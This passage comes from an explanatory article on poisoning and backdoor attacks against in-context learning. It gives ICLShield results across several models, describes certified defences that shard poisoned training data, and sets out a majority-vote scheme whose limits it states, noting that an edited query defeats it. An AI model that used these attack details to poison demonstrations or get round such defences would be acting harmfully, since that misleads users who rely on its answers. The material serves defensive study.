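| GPT-NeoX-20B, AG's News | 20.4 → 9.3 | 69.1 → 51.9 |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 100 → 76.4 | 87.6 → 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 47.6 → 17.2 | 94.7 → 94.4 |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 98.4 → 98.3 |
| GPT-4o, AG's News | 11.8 → 2.3 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

The defense can sharply reduce clean accuracy on older models, by as much as 17 points on AG's News, a dataset of news topics, and 19 points for OPT-66B. GPT-4o lost less than 1 point, but the attack rarely worked on that model even without the defense. When demonstrations contained a false reasoning step, ICLShield lowered how often Llama-3-8B repeated the step from 29% to 6% on commonsense questions, but only from 98% to 64% on arithmetic problems.

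### Certified limits on poisoned examples

A defender can't use the limit in Ren and colleagues' theory as a guarantee, because it depends on assumptions about the model and on odds that the defender can't observe directly. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that a prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides certificates of this kind for poisoned training data. Its defences divide the data into shards and aggregate the results, and they also lowered the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover training examples, not demonstrations, so they don't directly help a defender whose model is already frozen. Yu and colleagues leave certified robustness for retrieved demonstrations to future work.

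A defender can apply the same principle to a frozen model, for example by putting each of eight demonstrations in a separate prompt, asking the same question in all eight, and taking a majority vote. If seven prompts give one answer and one gives another, an attacker who changes two demonstrations can reduce the majority only to 5–3. The answer therefore stays the same whatever the attacker writes in those two, though changing a third could produce a tie.

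The guarantee still holds if the attacker adds examples to the pool, because each added example that the retriever selects displaces only one other. The guarantee would be weaker if the defender paired the demonstrations by rank, because one new example at the top could shift all the others down and change every pair.

This protection requires eight runs of the model, and each prompt contains less information. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with random demonstrations was 68.5% on RTE and 69.9% on TREC with two demonstrations, compared with 73.0% and 76.1% with eight. A vote might recover some of the lost accuracy. It offers no guarantee against an edited query, because the same altered question would appear in all eight prompts.
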